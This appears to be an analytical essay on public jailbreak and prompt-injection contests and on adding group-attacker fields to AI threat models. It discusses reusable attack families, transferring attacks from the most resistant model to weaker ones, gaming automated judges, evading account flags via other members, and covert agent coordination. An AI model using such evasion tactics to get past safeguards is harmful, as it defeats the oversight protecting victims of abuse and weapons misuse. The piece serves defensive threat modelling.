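| Anthropic's classifiers, February 2025 | 339 | over 300,000 | 4 entrants answered all eight questions | $55,000 |
| Agents breaking rules, March and April 2025 | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | over 62,000 | $171,800 |
| Hidden instructions, late 2025 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 |

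The prize money works out to about $2.80 per success in the spring contest and $4.60 in the later one, compared with almost $14,000 for each entrant who beat Anthropic's classifiers. People also compete for fun and reputation, and a success meant something different in each contest, so these figures aren't market prices. But the gap suggests how much more effort it can take to beat a strong, narrow defense.

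How success is spread among participants matters for defining "group size." In the late 2025 contest, the top 50 users accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged about 4,800 attempts and 152 successes each, compared with 79 attempts and 2.5 successes for each of the other users.

If the most active and most successful users were largely the same people, they did better mainly because they tried more. Their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's, roughly 3%. But they may have chosen harder targets, which would hide a difference in skill.

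Dziemian and colleagues found five families of nearly identical attacks that were unusually reusable, working across several scenarios and models. The largest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the families each came from a single person, so one such member could supply attacks to an entire forum.

Such a member would be most useful if they attacked the most resistant model first. The 44 attacks in the test set that had beaten that model worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while none of the attacks collected against one of the weaker models worked on the most resistant one. A crowd that targets several companies can therefore develop attacks against the most resistant model and reuse them on the rest. But reuse isn't perfectly reliable, because attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

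Success can be more evenly spread when the defenses are easier. In Anthropic's challenge, about 1% of participants got through every question. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports on another contest in which 72 players, about a third of the total, solved all 11 challenges, though many others solved very few.

### Why competitors aren't a cooperating crowd

Prizes give people a reason to keep their discoveries secret. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to answer all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest working prompt on each challenge. A rival could take the prize by finding a shorter prompt. Anyone who posted a good prompt early would have been helping rivals win.

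The results look consistent with limited sharing among participants. In the late 2025 contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had pooled what they learned, the success rate should have climbed over time. This is weak evidence, because the organizers introduced new scenarios during the contest. Several models also failed faster during some periods, perhaps after someone found a reusable method.

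In other ways, contests make attacks easier. Anthropic's participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, and participants didn't have to replace banned accounts.

Competitors also try to exploit weaknesses in the judging. In the spring contest, one person had to make an agent speak French against its rules and got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times. The automatic judge accepted this, although no company would worry much about it. Zou and colleagues found several such cases, so the 62,000 successful attacks include some that don't represent real failures by the agent.

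It's unclear whether contests overestimate or underestimate what a real crowd could do. A useful experiment would randomly assign some participants to share a chat room and a prize, and the rest to compete alone. The difference between the two groups' success rates would measure how much cooperation helps.

There are plenty of opportunities to try this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the hidden-instructions contest through August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty that it calls the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

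### How developers describe attackers

Developers usually describe attackers by their resources or their accounts. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes that the model without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors." Describing attackers by their resources makes sense for harms that require a laboratory or a trained team. It is harder to apply to a forum, whose members may have almost no money but together spend hundreds of hours a week looking for a jailbreak.

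According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the company trained the model to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also tests Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. These tests help against a crowd because OpenAI can use them to block a known method for everyone. The flag affects only the flagged user, so a member whose account looks suspicious can ask another member to send the request.

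In a September post, OpenAI says it has also made its safeguards better at using context from several conversations. The post describes stricter treatment for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, so its defenses still seem to focus mainly on individual accounts. But OpenAI can look across accounts, as it did when it found the July distillation campaign.

The same post reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a crowd needs only one attempt to succeed. If ten members each try a different method with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.915^10, or about 59%. For Sol, it would be over 99%. These estimates assume that the attempts are independent and ignore OpenAI's other safeguards, so they illustrate how to read a refusal rate and shouldn't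 be used as forecasts.

Anthropic is developing a framework with partners for rating the severity of jailbreaks and has published an early draft. A severity rating is a good place to record how many people already have a method and how easily others could copy it, because a prompt shared on a forum with 200,000 members is a bigger problem than the same prompt that only one researcher has.

The security nonprofit OWASP publishes a guide to threats against systems made of several AI agents. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) point out that the guide doesn't cover attackers who split a task among agents that each behave acceptably. They warn that monitoring one agent at a time would fail and that it would be hard to work out who was responsible. They propose adding this threat to the guide, along with agents that learn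 to coordinate covertly. A provider faces much the same problem when different people submit the parts of a task.

Wang and colleagues argue that a realistic attack on a hosted model should work within a limited number of queries, because the company can fix weaknesses and ban users. That assumption is sound for one person with one account, but banning one member of a crowd removes only that member's share of the queries. The crowd's limit therefore depends on how many accounts it has and how much a replacement costs.

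### Five fields to add

If a threat model already covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, it needs five more fields to describe a group. The last column shows example entries for Brightroom, a fictional photo editor with two million users. The attackers are forum members who want sexual images of real people.

| Field | What to state | Brightroom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group size | How many people could use a method, and how many look for new ones | 2,000 members, 40 of them searching |
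| Share of findings passed on | How often a discovery reaches the rest of the group | Half |
| Accounts and their price | How many accounts the group has, and the cost of another | One per member, $1 for a replacement |
| Adaptation time | How long the group needs after a fix to find another method | Five days |
| What the defender can link | Which shared traits reveal the group, and how many accounts they catch | Similar wording, which reveals 60% of the accounts using a method after one day |

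The first field has two numbers because a minority seems to do most of the searching in both contests and forums. The second field affects how much harm each discovery does. Half of Brightroom's discoveries reach all 2,000 members, so a discovery reaches about 1,000 people on average.

Suppose Brightroom takes two days to fix each weakness, and a member with a working method makes three images a day. The forum then has a method for two days out of every seven, or eight days in every 28. The expected total is 1,000 × 8 × 3 = 24,000 images. The next table changes one thing at a time.

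| Change | Images in 28 days |
| --- | --- |
| None | 24,000 |
| Cut the daily limit from 50 images per account to 10 | 24,000 |
| Suspend the linked accounts after one day, and members buy replacements | about 24,000 |
| Suspend the linked accounts after one day, and nobody replaces them | about 10,600 |
| Fix each weakness in one day | 14,000 |
| Block close variants too, so that adaptation takes ten days | 14,000 |
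| Persuade more finders to report privately, so that only a quarter of discoveries spread | 12,000 |

Brightroom would have received different advice if the threat model had included only one user. Someone running a script on one account could make 50 images a day, so cutting the limit to 10 would prevent 80% of them. The same cut would not prevent any of the forum's images, because each member makes only three.

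Whether suspensions work depends on the price of a new account. About 600 members would lose their accounts each time a method spread through the forum at its average rate, and replacing all the lost accounts would cost the group about $2,400 over the 28 days. If nobody bought a replacement, the forum would lose an average of 30% of its remaining accounts with each new method. Many people would pay a dollar for a new account, but most hobbyists probably wouldn't pay $30.

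One attacker with 1,000 accounts could also make 24,000 images, but the victims would probably be different. A thousand forum members can each upload photos of their own classmates, coworkers and former partners. A single attacker knows far fewer people, and Brightroom could stop the abuse by catching that one person.

Brightroom can measure some of these fields better than others. It can estimate adaptation time from its own logs of when each fix went live and when the next method appeared. It can test what it can link by having staff attack the service from accounts the detection team doesn't know about. Group size is harder to measure, because a public member count includes people who never attack anything and misses private groups. The share of findings passed on is probably the hardest, since a provider rarely learns about discoveries that people keep to themselves. These last two are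 uncertain enough that a range is better than a single figure.

The calculation has to change if one success would be catastrophic. Suppose Brightroom's owner also runs a chatbot with safeguards about as strong as Anthropic's in early 2025, and fears a universal jailbreak that reveals how to make a chemical weapon. The owner then needs to know how soon the group might find its first method, and the number of images per member is irrelevant. Anthropic's participants needed about 3,700 hours to produce one clear universal jailbreak. If the forum's 40 searchers each spent ten hours a week, they would reach that total in a little over nine weeks.

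Nine weeks is a very rough estimate, because it rests on one success in one contest. The search could take longer, because the searchers would lack an automatic grader and might lose their accounts, or less time, because they could compare notes. The owner should also state how many members would use such a method and whether the searchers would give it to them. If the 40 searchers are hobbyists, for example, they might report a weapons jailbreak to the company instead of sharing it.
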